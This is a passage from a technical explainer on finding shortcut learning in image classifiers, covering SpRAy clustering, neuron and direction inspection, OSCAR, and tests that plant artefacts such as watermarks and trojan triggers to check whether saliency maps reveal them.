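The formula also overestimates the chance of finding a shortcut because it treats each map as an independent chance to notice it. A reader who sees nothing odd in a highlighted diaphragm on the first map will probably see nothing odd in it on the three-hundredth. Suppose half of all readers would spot a certain shortcut immediately and the other half never would. The average d is 0.5, but one reader's chance of finding the shortcut never exceeds 50% however many maps she reads, so adding a second reader would help more than giving the first another thousand maps.

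Colin and colleagues found that the value of extra maps varies between tasks. They tested people after 5, 10 and 15 training images. On wolves and huskies, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's answers correctly 78%, 86% and 84% of the time, compared with 56%, 66% and 63% for people who had seen none. Most of the benefit came from the first five maps. On two similar kinds of fox, none of the six methods gave a significant benefit, and after 15 images the Grad-CAM group scored 54%, against 59% without maps. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed people which parts of an image the classifier used but not what it detected there. Fifteen maps are too few to rule out a benefit from 300. On the foxes, scores rose from test to test with two of the six methods, and the SmoothGrad group went from 50% to 55% and then 61%.

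Experts can read maps for every class and still miss a shortcut, as happened with PASCAL VOC. The deep network in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* accepted only square images, so the researchers resized each photograph to make its longer side 256 pixels and filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, the border is mostly plain blue sky, so the filling was a uniform blue strip, which the network learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane.

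The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network was using the padding around aeroplane images. They found this only with SpRAy, a program that groups similar heatmaps, which split the aeroplane heatmaps into clearly separate groups. When they padded the images differently, the network's output changed strongly, confirming that it relied on the padding.

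Rarity probably doesn't explain the miss, because every photograph that isn't square has padding. A more likely explanation is that a bright patch of blue at the edge of an aeroplane photograph looks like sky, where aeroplanes are usually found. If so, d was close to zero for these readers, and a larger sample would not have helped them.

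## Two inspection routes: through the inputs and through the model's internal features

Software such as SpRAy, which revealed the padding around the aeroplane photographs, sorts the saliency maps for thousands of inputs into groups, so the engineer can judge a few groups instead of every map. This still inspects the model through its inputs. She can also inspect it through its internal features, by looking at what the network's neurons respond to instead of at individual predictions.

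### One table of scores, compared by row or by column

Pahde and colleagues describe both routes as searches for outliers. Both can start from the scores that layer-wise relevance propagation gives each neuron as it works back to the pixels. These scores fit in a table with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. The input route compares rows to find images that the model handles unusually, and the internal-feature route compares columns to find neurons with an unusual role.

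Here is an invented example with four photographs of skin lesions and the scores of four neurons for the class "benign".

| Photograph | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, lesion only | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, lesion only | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, lesion and plaster | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, lesion and plaster | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Cosine similarity is a common measure that, for scores like these, runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same proportions). For photographs 1 and 2 it is (5·4 + 4·5) / (√41 · √41) = 0.98, while for photographs 1 and 3 it is 0.18. The rows therefore fall into two pairs, and opening photographs 3 and 4 reveals the plasters. The columns also form pairs. Neurons A and B have a similarity of 0.96 and neurons C and D have 0.98, but A and C have only 0.21. Looking up the photographs with the highest scores for C and D also reveals the plasters.

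Pahde and colleagues found both patterns in work on melanoma, a skin cancer. In the ISIC2019 collection of skin photographs, coloured plasters appear mostly next to benign lesions. They found an outlying cluster of photographs that all contained plasters, and an outlying cluster of neurons that responded to plasters instead of to anything clinically relevant.

An outlier is only a candidate shortcut, because unusual behaviour can be medically valid but rare. Pahde and colleagues therefore leave it to domain experts to judge each cluster. A neuron that responds to plasters and has a high relevance score suggests that the network relies on them, but confirming this still requires testing the network on an edited photograph.

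### Sorting maps with SpRAy

The best-known method for sorting maps is spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* introduced. It handles one class at a time:

1. The program computes a map for every image of the class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. It shrinks each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the pixel scores in each cell.
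3. It builds a similarity graph, in which each of the n maps has a link to the log n maps most like it. For 500 maps, that is about six links each.
4. It divides the graph into clusters with many links inside them and few between them.
5. A person looks at the maps and images in each cluster and decides whether they show a shortcut.

The fourth step gives the method its name, because it uses the spectrum of a matrix, meaning its eigenvalues. Let W be the matrix that has a 1 wherever two maps have a link and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The program computes

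L = D − W

and finds the eigenvalues of L. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. If each of the four photographs above has a link only to its nearest neighbour, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes their eigenvalues small instead of zero. The program therefore looks for a sudden jump to larger values, called the eigengap.

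SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse photographs into four clusters. In one, the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The other two both showed the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The researchers got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 cells. When they clustered the photographs instead of the maps, they got groups with similar scenes and colours in which the tag did not stand out.

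The eigenvalues can also show which classes to examine first. If the second-smallest is close to zero, the maps of that class fall into at least two well-separated groups. The researchers ranked all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by this number. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a clear gap before the third class. The classifier relied on the tag for horses and on the water for boats. The ranking can miss shortcuts, though, so it doesn't replace looking at the clusters. The same classifier also used plain, uniform background in the upper half of the image as evidence of an aeroplane. This hardly showed in the eigenvalues, and the researchers noticed it only in a t-SNE plot, which places similar maps near each other.

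A separate cluster is not always a fault. The researchers also applied SpRAy to a network that played the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The main clusters matched phases of the game, including the early phase, when the wall was mostly intact, and the final phase, after the network had used a strategy common among human players and dug a tunnel to send the ball above the wall.

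SpRAy's main weakness is that it compares maps cell by cell, so it groups them by where the high scores are. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark that moves between images would probably produce several clusters, one for each position. The two clusters for the horse tag may be an example of this. If a watermark appeared in a random corner, each of four clusters would contain only a quarter of the affected images, and a person might not realise that the clusters belong together.

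One remedy is to cluster the scores of neurons inside the network instead of the pixel scores. If the program keeps only each neuron's highest score over all positions, a neuron that detects watermarks gets a similar value whichever corner the watermark is in. But these scores come without a picture, so the person judging a cluster has to work out what its images have in common.

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three programs that together carry out SpRAy. Zennit computes the maps for networks written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and lets users choose a different propagation rule for each part of a network. CoRelAy shrinks the maps and clusters them. It stores intermediate results, so a user who changes one setting doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. ViRelAy, a web application, displays the clusters next to the images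 and heatmaps and lets reviewers bookmark and share what they find.

### Named regions and comparisons between models

Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by giving each part of an image a name. They use a segmentation model, which outlines objects and their parts, to mark regions such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark". Their Segment Attribution Table then lists the average score in each region. If region i has Zᵢ pixels and pixel p has score Aₚ, the value is

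aᵢ = | (1/Zᵢ) · Σₚ Aₚ |

where the sum runs over the pixels in the region. They take the absolute value after averaging, so positive and negative scores in the same region cancel out. In their experiment with watermarked zebras, the watermark had the highest average over all images, at 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. The random corner did not matter, because every watermark counted towards the same row.

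The ranking of regions depends on how the tables for single images are combined. Suppose a watermark scores 0.0135 but appears in only 5 of 100 photographs, while a mane scores 0.0051 in all of them. If each region's score is averaged over only the photographs that contain it, the watermark ranks first. If a missing region counts as zero, the watermark's average falls to about 0.0007 and the mane ranks first. Hinns and Martens offer both versions and warn that counting missing regions as zero can hide rare cases.

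They also tried the tables on photographs of six actions, each with a typical setting in the training data, such as rock walls for climbing and the water's surface for fishing. They trained one network on these photographs and another on a mixture that included other settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person had the highest score in only one of the six combinations of network and action, fewer than one might expect. In all three classes, the person scored higher in the network with more varied training data, while regions such as rock, water and sea generally scored lower. The difference between the two networks is easier to interpret than the scores of one, because nobody knows how high "rock" should score in a good classifier.

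Someone has to choose the table's regions in advance. For classes from ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic regions per class and edited the lists by hand. The segmentation model can also outline regions without a list, but a shortcut gets no row if nobody lists it and the segmentation model doesn't outline it. The tables are therefore better suited to measuring a suspected shortcut across many images than to finding one that nobody has thought of.

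AttributionScanner, by Xuan and colleagues, lists accuracy and confidence for groups of images and needs no list of regions. It weights the network's internal activations by an attribution map, so that the parts of the image that mattered to the prediction count more, and groups images with similar weighted activations. The user sees a mosaic of highlighted image parts for each group and can label the whole group at once. If the map highlights the wrong part, the grouping will be wrong too.

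OSCAR, a method designed partly for medical images, compares models instead of groups of images. It requires three: the model under test, a baseline trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. For each model, OSCAR ranks image regions by their attribution scores across the dataset. If the tested model relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's.

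Some resemblance is to be expected anyway, because the middle of a chest X-ray may matter for almost any question. OSCAR therefore also uses partial correlations, which remove the agreement that a third ranking accounts for. Let r be the correlation between two rankings, and let T, A and B stand for the tested, attribute and baseline models. The partial correlation between T and A, given B, is

(r(T,A) − r(T,B) · r(A,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²) · (1 − r(A,B)²))

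Suppose r(T,A) is 0.6. If r(T,B) is 0.75 and r(A,B) is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, and the baseline explains all the agreement. If r(T,B) is 0.5 and r(A,B) is 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.59, and nearly all the agreement remains. This method is useful for attributes that people can't see in an X-ray, because nobody has to spot anything odd in a heatmap. But two models can use the same region for different reasons, so even a high partial correlation isn't proof of a shortcut.

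| Method | What it needs in advance | What a person judges |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Images sorted by class, access to the network's internals | Each cluster of maps |
| Segment Attribution Tables | A segmentation model and usually a list of regions | Which regions should matter |
| AttributionScanner | Access to internal activations | Each group of images |
| OSCAR | Labels for the suspected attribute, balanced data, two further models | Whether the agreement points to a shortcut |

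### Judging neurons instead of images

The usual way to find out what a neuron responds to is to look at the images that activate it most. Pahde and colleagues describe looking instead at the images in which the neuron contributes most to the class score. This better indicates whether the model relies on the neuron, because a neuron can be highly active without affecting the prediction.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) had people judge neurons from a network trained to withstand small input changes meant to fool it. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five neurons in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the class score on average, which gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs. For each pair, crowd workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most strongly, with the relevant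 part highlighted, and decided whether that part belonged to the object or merely tended to appear with it, as fingers do with plasters.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features (14%) to be spurious. These features affected 93 of the 232 classes (40%). The percentage of classes is much higher because each class had five features, and one spurious feature was enough to count the class as affected. A feature can be among the top five and still make little difference to the prediction, so the affected classes are not necessarily unreliable.

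Singla and Feizi then applied each judgement to many other images without asking anyone again. This works only if the neuron responds to the same thing in those images as in the first five. They tested this by showing workers more images with high activations, and for the large majority of features the workers agreed that the highlighted part was the same. The test gives less evidence about images that activate the neuron weakly, where the neuron may be responding to something else.

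A single neuron is often an imperfect detector. Several neurons may respond to the same thing, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. If h is the list of weights and a(x) is the list of activations for image x, the score for the direction is

s(x) = h · a(x)

that is, each activation times its weight, added up. Pahde and colleagues computed such directions from images labelled for artefacts such as plasters, rulers and pacemakers, and used the score to rank images that they had not used for this. The directions generally separated images with and without the artefact better than the best single neuron did. The layer also mattered. Directions from late layers could find pacemakers, for instance, but those from early layers could not. This method needs labelled examples, so it can extend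 the search for a known shortcut but can't start one.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found directions without such labels. For a class k, they multiplied each activation in the last hidden layer by its weight in the class score:

ψₖ(x) = wₖ ⊙ a(x)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries of ψₖ(x) add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the images of a class differ most. If vₗ is the l-th direction and ψ̄ₖ is the class average, the contribution of that direction is

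αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) · (vₗ · (ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ))

The contributions of all directions add up to the difference between the image's class score and the class average. Each direction therefore accounts for a definite part of the score, and a person can judge the direction by looking at the images where it contributes most.

There are too many directions for people to judge them all. According to Pahde and colleagues, Neuhaus and colleagues kept only the top 128 directions per class and ranked them by how confidently the model classified images along each one, so that reviewers could start with the most suspicious. With 1,000 classes, keeping 128 per class would still leave 128,000 directions to review.

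They also tested the reviewers' findings by collecting photographs that showed the spurious feature without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird, and checking whether the model still predicted the class. If it did, that is stronger evidence of reliance than a judgement about a neuron, because there is no hummingbird to explain the prediction. But this test isolates the feature less well than adding or removing it alone would, since a photograph of a feeder may also contain leaves and a blurred garden that the model associates with hummingbirds.

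In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the neuron judgements to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of 5,000 class-neuron pairs, 630 (13%) were spurious, close to the share in Salient ImageNet. They used the spurious neurons to rank the images in each class by how evident the shortcut was. The gap between a model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking gives an estimate of its bias. For example, if a model recognises 95% of the hummingbirds next to feeders and 70% of those elsewhere, the gap is 25 percentage points.

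The ranking comes from one network but works for any other, because it only sorts images. Moayeri and colleagues measured the gaps of 89 models and found that the same classes tended to have large gaps in most of them. They conclude that the training data influences this bias much more than the training method does. However, hummingbirds away from feeders may also be smaller or blurrier in the photographs, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap.

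### Both routes on the same network

Pahde and colleagues applied two versions of each route to the same melanoma network. Its training photographs contained rulers, plasters and other artefacts from ordinary clinical work, and the researchers had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, around some of the melanomas. They analysed only the melanoma class, because clusters might otherwise have reproduced the classes.

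Neurons can be clustered by their relevance scores or compared using a method called DORA. For each neuron, DORA generates an image that activates it as strongly as possible, then measures how the other neurons respond to that image. Neurons count as similar if they respond to each other's images. Because DORA generates the images itself, it needs no dataset.

| Method | What it compares | Outliers that the researchers highlight |
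|---|---|---|
| SpRAy on pixel scores | Images | Black circle |
| SpRAy on neuron scores | Images | Black circle, ruler |
| DORA | Neurons, by activation | Ruler, white hair |
| Clustering of relevance scores | Neurons, by relevance | Ruler, bluish tint |

SpRAy on pixel scores found the circle, which is always in about the same place, but not the rulers. When Pahde and colleagues marked the ruler images in that plot, the images were scattered across it. Clustering by neuron scores grouped these images together. Both methods that compare neurons found rulers, along with hair and a colour tint that the image clusters had not revealed, but the researchers do not list the planted circle among the outliers from these two methods. An engineer who used only one of the four methods would have missed at least one of these candidate shortcuts.

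The search for outliers can miss a shortcut that dominates the model's behaviour, because it may not look unusual. In their other experiments, a timestamp that the researchers had added to images of the digestive tract did not clearly stand out among the neurons. For such cases, they suggest PCX, a method that groups all images of a class by their neuron scores and describes each group's typical pattern, so a person also sees the strategies that the model uses most often.

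The researchers brightened the chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. The change did not stand out clearly among the neurons, but SpRAy and PCX both revealed it. Brightness has no location that a heatmap could mark, but a group of maps can still differ from the rest in its overall pattern, even if none of them shows what the difference is. A reader would have to notice that the images in the group are brighter.

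Pahde and colleagues also confirmed that the models relied on the planted artefacts. When they added each artefact to test images from every class, the uncorrected models were much less accurate than on clean images. The experiment therefore shows that these methods can find real shortcuts, but not how often they would find one for somebody who didn't know what was there.

### SpRAy under harder conditions

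Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in 2026 as part of a comparison of methods for correcting models that rely on shortcuts. They work at the Technical University of Berlin, where several of SpRAy's inventors worked. Their results show how SpRAy performs when data is scarce. The results don't show which route is better, because the study didn't test any method that inspects neurons to find shortcuts.

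Most of the datasets had only 1,000 training and validation images. In the symmetric version of each, 490 of the 500 images in a class had the shortcut value typical of that class, and the other ten had the opposite. One dataset used coloured squares, where the class depended on the square's brightness and the shortcut was the background's brightness. Another used faces, with smiling as the class and the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut. In the third, the task was to detect cancer in tissue, and the shortcut was a tint that differed between two hospitals. In the last, the class was blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender.

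The table shows how well SpRAy picked out the ten untypical images. The numbers of correct images are calculated from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

| Class and shortcut | Images that SpRAy put in the small group | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dark squares, background brightness | 10 | 10 |
| Bright squares, background brightness | 11 | 9 |
| Not smiling, watermark opacity | 30 | 6 |
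| Smiling, watermark opacity | 12 | 7 |
| Healthy tissue, hospital tint | No usable clusters | – |
| Cancerous tissue, hospital tint | 11 | 8 |
| Blond and not blond, gender | No usable clusters | – |

The watermark result is disappointing because SpRAy's best-known success was finding a copyright tag. But here every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied, so the images did not divide cleanly into those with and without one. Delzer and Bender also point to the small number of atypical images, which may have been too different from each other to form a group.

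Even these results took a lot of manual work. Delzer and Bender tried four standard algorithms for dividing the images into clusters, but the algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew plots with many different settings and outlined the clusters by hand in ViRelAy. The choice of network layer had the largest effect. A middle layer worked best for the squares, while late layers usually worked best for the more complex images. Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for, so they could tell when a plot had separated it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

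An engineer can't choose the settings by checking which maps look best, either. Maps that were easy to interpret often led to poor clusters for the faces, while less readable maps led to good clusters for the squares. Delzer and Bender suggest that clustering depends on whether the maps are consistent within a group and different between groups, which can be true even when the maps make no sense to a person.

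SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature the researchers had not intended. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of a few pictures, and in the photographs of blond people, it grouped by background colour. This is a failure if the aim is to label a particular shortcut. For an engineer with no particular shortcut in mind, the black bar would be a useful candidate to investigate, because it appeared in only one class and so predicted the label.

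Errors in the groups can make later corrections harmful. One correction method, RR-ClArC, penalises a network for responding to the direction that represents the shortcut. On photographs of ovarian follicles, where size was the shortcut, it raised average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. Another method did slightly better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones (78.3% against 76.6%), but the test set had only about 150 images, so such a small difference means little.

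Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which had the highest average accuracy on six of nine datasets, does not need groups. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction, and a teacher decides whether the true class has also changed. If the network now predicts "smiling" but only the watermark is different, the image goes back into the training data with its original label. However, Delzer and Bender used a second network, trained on unbiased data, as the teacher. They generated four altered images for each original, so a human teacher would have had to judge up to 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000.

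### Judgements, rare shortcuts and visibility

Both routes need far fewer human judgements than reading maps one by one. The sampling calculation gave 299 maps per class for a shortcut seen on 1% of maps, which comes to 69,368 maps for the 232 classes of Salient ImageNet. Singla and Feizi needed decisions on 1,160 features, with five images for each. If SpRAy produced four clusters for every class, as it did for horses, a person would have to judge 928 clusters. This doesn't include the work of finding settings that produce clear clusters, which took Delzer and Bender considerable effort.

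Inspecting neurons has a clear advantage for rare shortcuts if some neuron responds to the shortcut. Suppose 10 of 10,000 radiographs have a hospital tag and one neuron detects it perfectly. The five radiographs that activate this neuron most strongly will all show the tag, whereas five random ones would have only a 0.5% chance of including a tag. But researchers first have to choose that neuron. If they select neurons by average contribution to the class score, as in Salient ImageNet, a neuron that adds 5 points on 2% of images, or 0.1 points on average, will rank below one that adds 0.5 points on every image. They could look at all the neurons instead, but the last hidden layer of a ResNet50, a common image network, has 2,048 of them, and each may matter to several classes.

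SpRAy has a different limitation, which is that it can miss rare shortcuts. With 500 maps, it links each map to its six nearest neighbours. If only three photographs show the shortcut, each of their maps has only two others like it and must link to at least four ordinary maps, so the three can't form a separate group. A larger dataset helps if it contains more examples of the shortcut. Fewer links per map would also help, but would split the ordinary maps into more groups for someone to judge.

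Both routes can find shortcuts that aren't distinct objects, such as the tint and the brightness, but both normally require a person to recognise what a set of images has in common. A radiologist might see nothing unusual in a cluster of X-rays from one scanner, or in the X-rays that most strongly activate a neuron that detects that scanner. Records of where the images came from could reveal the connection. With OSCAR, the user doesn't need to see the shortcut but has to name it first.

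When a neuron responds to several concepts, the images that activate it most may show only one of them. If it responds strongly to rulers and less strongly to a certain skin texture, the top five images may all show rulers. A reviewer would call the neuron spurious, but switching it off would also remove the texture information. Using a direction instead of a neuron can reduce this problem, but directions can also mix concepts. Pahde and colleagues warn that correcting a model along such a direction may damage valid features.

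Human mistakes also matter more when each judgement covers many images. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 genuine features and 160 spurious ones, and are wrong 5% of the time. They would correctly flag 152 spurious features but also 50 genuine ones, so about a quarter of the flagged features would be false alarms. A majority vote among five reviewers would remove nearly all of these errors if the reviewers erred independently. It would not help with a feature that looks irrelevant to every layperson but matters to a specialist.

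The model can sometimes reveal such mistakes. Pahde and colleagues used their directions to rank skin photographs labelled as having no ruler, and chest X-rays labelled as having no pacemaker. The images near the top of each ranking did contain the ruler or pacemaker, which the labellers had missed.

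## Tests with planted shortcuts: what maps reveal when the answer is known

When a map of a real model doesn't highlight a hospital tag, the engineer can't tell whether the method missed the tag or the model ignores it. Researchers therefore test maps by planting shortcuts. They add an artefact to the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the maps highlight it.

### Why other tests of maps fall short

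Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* why none of the easier ways to test a map is conclusive. One of these tests checks whether the map highlights what an expert would look at. Agreement with an expert shows that a map is plausible, but not that it is faithful to what the model used. For example, a model can reach the same diagnosis as a doctor by reading a watermark, and a correct map of that model should look wrong to the doctor.

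Researchers can also delete the highest-scoring features and see whether the prediction changes. This test fails when either of two features is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia if a radiograph has a tag or a cloudy lung, and one radiograph has both. Deleting the tag doesn't change the prediction, so the test would count the tag as irrelevant. If the researchers deleted the cloudiness first, the test would count the cloudiness as irrelevant instead.

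A more laborious version of the test is to train a new model on data without the feature. If the original model relied on the tag but the new one does equally well using the lung, the test wrongly suggests that the original didn't rely on the tag.

### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted a shortcut in the backgrounds of 10,000 photographs, half of birds and half of dogs. They placed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. When they showed it only the sky or bamboo background, it predicted the matching animal 97% of the time.

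They then used 15 attribution methods to make maps for images with the planted backgrounds, and compared each map with two masks that represent the right answer. The plain mask gives the whole background a high score and the animal none. The weighted mask multiplies the plain mask by the method's own map of the same background without the animal.

For the comparison they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. Software slides a small window over both images and computes, for each position,

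SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + A)(2c + B) / ((m₁² + m₂² + A)(v₁ + v₂ + B))

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean brightness of the two windows, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, c is their covariance, and A and B are small constants that prevent division by zero. It then averages over all positions. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Adebayo and colleagues report 0.000003 for a map of random noise.

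If a window is completely black in both maps, all the means and variances are zero and the formula gives AB/AB = 1, the score for perfect agreement. Two maps that are black in the same 90% of windows therefore score at least 0.9, even if the other 10% have nothing in common, provided those windows don't score below zero.

| Method | SSIM with plain mask | SSIM with weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
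| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

With the weighted mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps identify the background. They say the plain mask gives similar evidence. That is true of 13 methods, which scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but not of SmoothGrad Squared, which squares the SmoothGrad map, or VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

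These two methods did worst with the plain mask and best with the weighted one, probably because squaring pushes small scores towards zero, which leaves the map almost black. The weighted mask comes from the same method, so it is almost black too, and the two match. A high score with the weighted mask therefore shows that a method treats the background the same way with and without the animal, but not that it gives the background much weight, so the plain mask is the better test.

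Zhou and colleagues object to both masks. They trained a model on the same data and found it highly accurate on either the background or the animal alone. If the model uses both, a map that gives the animal some of the score is correct but is marked down under both masks. Even a map that leaves the animal dark is ambiguous, because cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole whose outline the model could recognise. The 97% accuracy shows that the background is enough for the model, but the model may also use the rest of the image.

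### Would people sell the model?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to judge models using saliency maps. All came from a university mailing list, and most had some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, then answered whether they would recommend the model for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

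The models in this study sorted dogs into ten breeds. In the training data for the shortcut model, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

| Map shown | Normal model: median (mean) | Shortcut model: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

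Participants clearly preferred the normal model when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps. For every kind of map, most said the shortcut model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the shortcut model. They more firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, whose median ratings were 1 or 2, but they mostly cited its wrong predictions as the reason. The shortcut model's test photographs had the same backgrounds as in training, so wrong predictions would rarely have revealed the shortcut.

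With Integrated Gradients, the shortcut model received a slightly higher mean rating than the normal one, so those maps did not help. It is also hard to say how much the other maps helped, because no group judged the models without maps, and anyone could see from the photographs alone that the beagles were all standing in a canyon.

### Making sure the model has no alternative

Zhou and colleagues designed a planting procedure that rules out the alternative explanation they had found in the bird and dog data. They first scramble the labels, so that each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. They then add the artefact to every image that now has the positive label.

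With r = 0.5, the new labels are coin tosses, so nothing in the original photographs can predict them. A model that ignores the artefact would be right half the time on average. Its chance of reaching 95% accuracy on a test set of 200 images is about 1 in 10⁴⁴, so a model that does must be using the artefact.

They trained 100 such networks on pairs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern. The artefacts were a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe with altered colours, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark made of the letters "IMG" and four digits. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues computed the share of the map that fell in the region R where the artefact could appear:

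share = (sum of |φᵢ| over pixels i in R) / (sum of |φᵢ| over all pixels)

The region covers every place where the artefact might be. For instance, if a watermark might appear anywhere in a rectangle, a model can legitimately check the whole rectangle to conclude that there is no watermark.

Since these networks had almost no other information to use, the share should be close to 100%. None of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map of random scores would put 40% there. The methods were also worse at explaining why an image without a watermark was negative than why an image with one was positive, which the next section discusses.

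A low share doesn't always mean a reader would miss the artefact. Suppose the region covers 10% of the image and every pixel in it scores 5, while noise gives every other pixel a score of 1. The share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 36%, but the region would be five times as bright as the rest of the map and easy to see. Zhou and colleagues' results show that the methods give much of the score to pixels that can't have helped, but they don't measure how often a reader would overlook the artefact.

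Two of their other experiments are harder to dismiss because they measure how the share changes. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be using the artefact more, so the share should rise too. The share rose reliably only for SHAP with the watermark, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations.

They also varied r from 0.5 to 1. When r is higher, the original photographs are more informative and the model has less need of the artefact. The Shapley value gives a lower limit for the share that a perfect model's artefact should receive:

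share ≥ 1.5 − r

The limit is 100% at r = 0.5, 80% at r = 0.7, and 50% at r = 1. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, followed this pattern for the watermark but not for the other artefacts. The plain gradient followed it only on images with the watermark.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers examine the model they care about, they train other models that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. In the knee example, the engineer could shuffle the labels of her radiographs, paste a tag on the ones now labeled positive, train a model on them and check whether the maps highlight the tag. If they don't, she has no reason to trust a map that shows no shortcut in the real model.

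In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden response that someone trains into a network so that a certain trigger makes it predict a chosen class. The triggers were small patches, image styles and natural objects. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, and the methods often failed to identify it. They point out that explaining existing images can only expose triggers that appear in those images, and they also tested methods that synthesise images from the network itself.

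### Tags, stripes and blur

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what the artefact was and where to look for it. An engineer who has never thought of the tag won't know to check for it, and the radiographs she reads may not contain one. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters.

They planted three artefacts: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The models' three tasks were to sort hand radiographs into five age groups, grade arthritis in knee radiographs and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each case the artefact accompanied one class, such as pre-puberty for the hands. They trained five models for each condition from different random starting points, and used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on the artefact. They made maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided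 backpropagation.

Let E(f, x) be the map of model f for input x. The shortcut model is fₛ and the normal model is fₙ. The input x has no artefact, x′ is the same input with the artefact added, and g is a map that marks only the artefact. All the measures use structural similarity:

known signal = SSIM( E(fₛ, x′), g )

cause for concern = SSIM( E(fₛ, x), E(fₙ, x) )

false alarm = SSIM( E(fₙ, x′), E(fₛ, x′) )

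The known-signal measure compares the shortcut model's map with the right answer, so it should be high. The cause-for-concern measure applies to an engineer who has only clean images. If it is high, the shortcut model's maps look like a normal model's, and she would have no warning. A high false-alarm value means a normal model's map of a tagged image looks like the shortcut model's map. Adebayo and colleagues also compare the normal model's map directly with g, and the last column of this table shows the result. The values are for the tag on hand radiographs.

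| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal model against g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

As a rule of thumb, they treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

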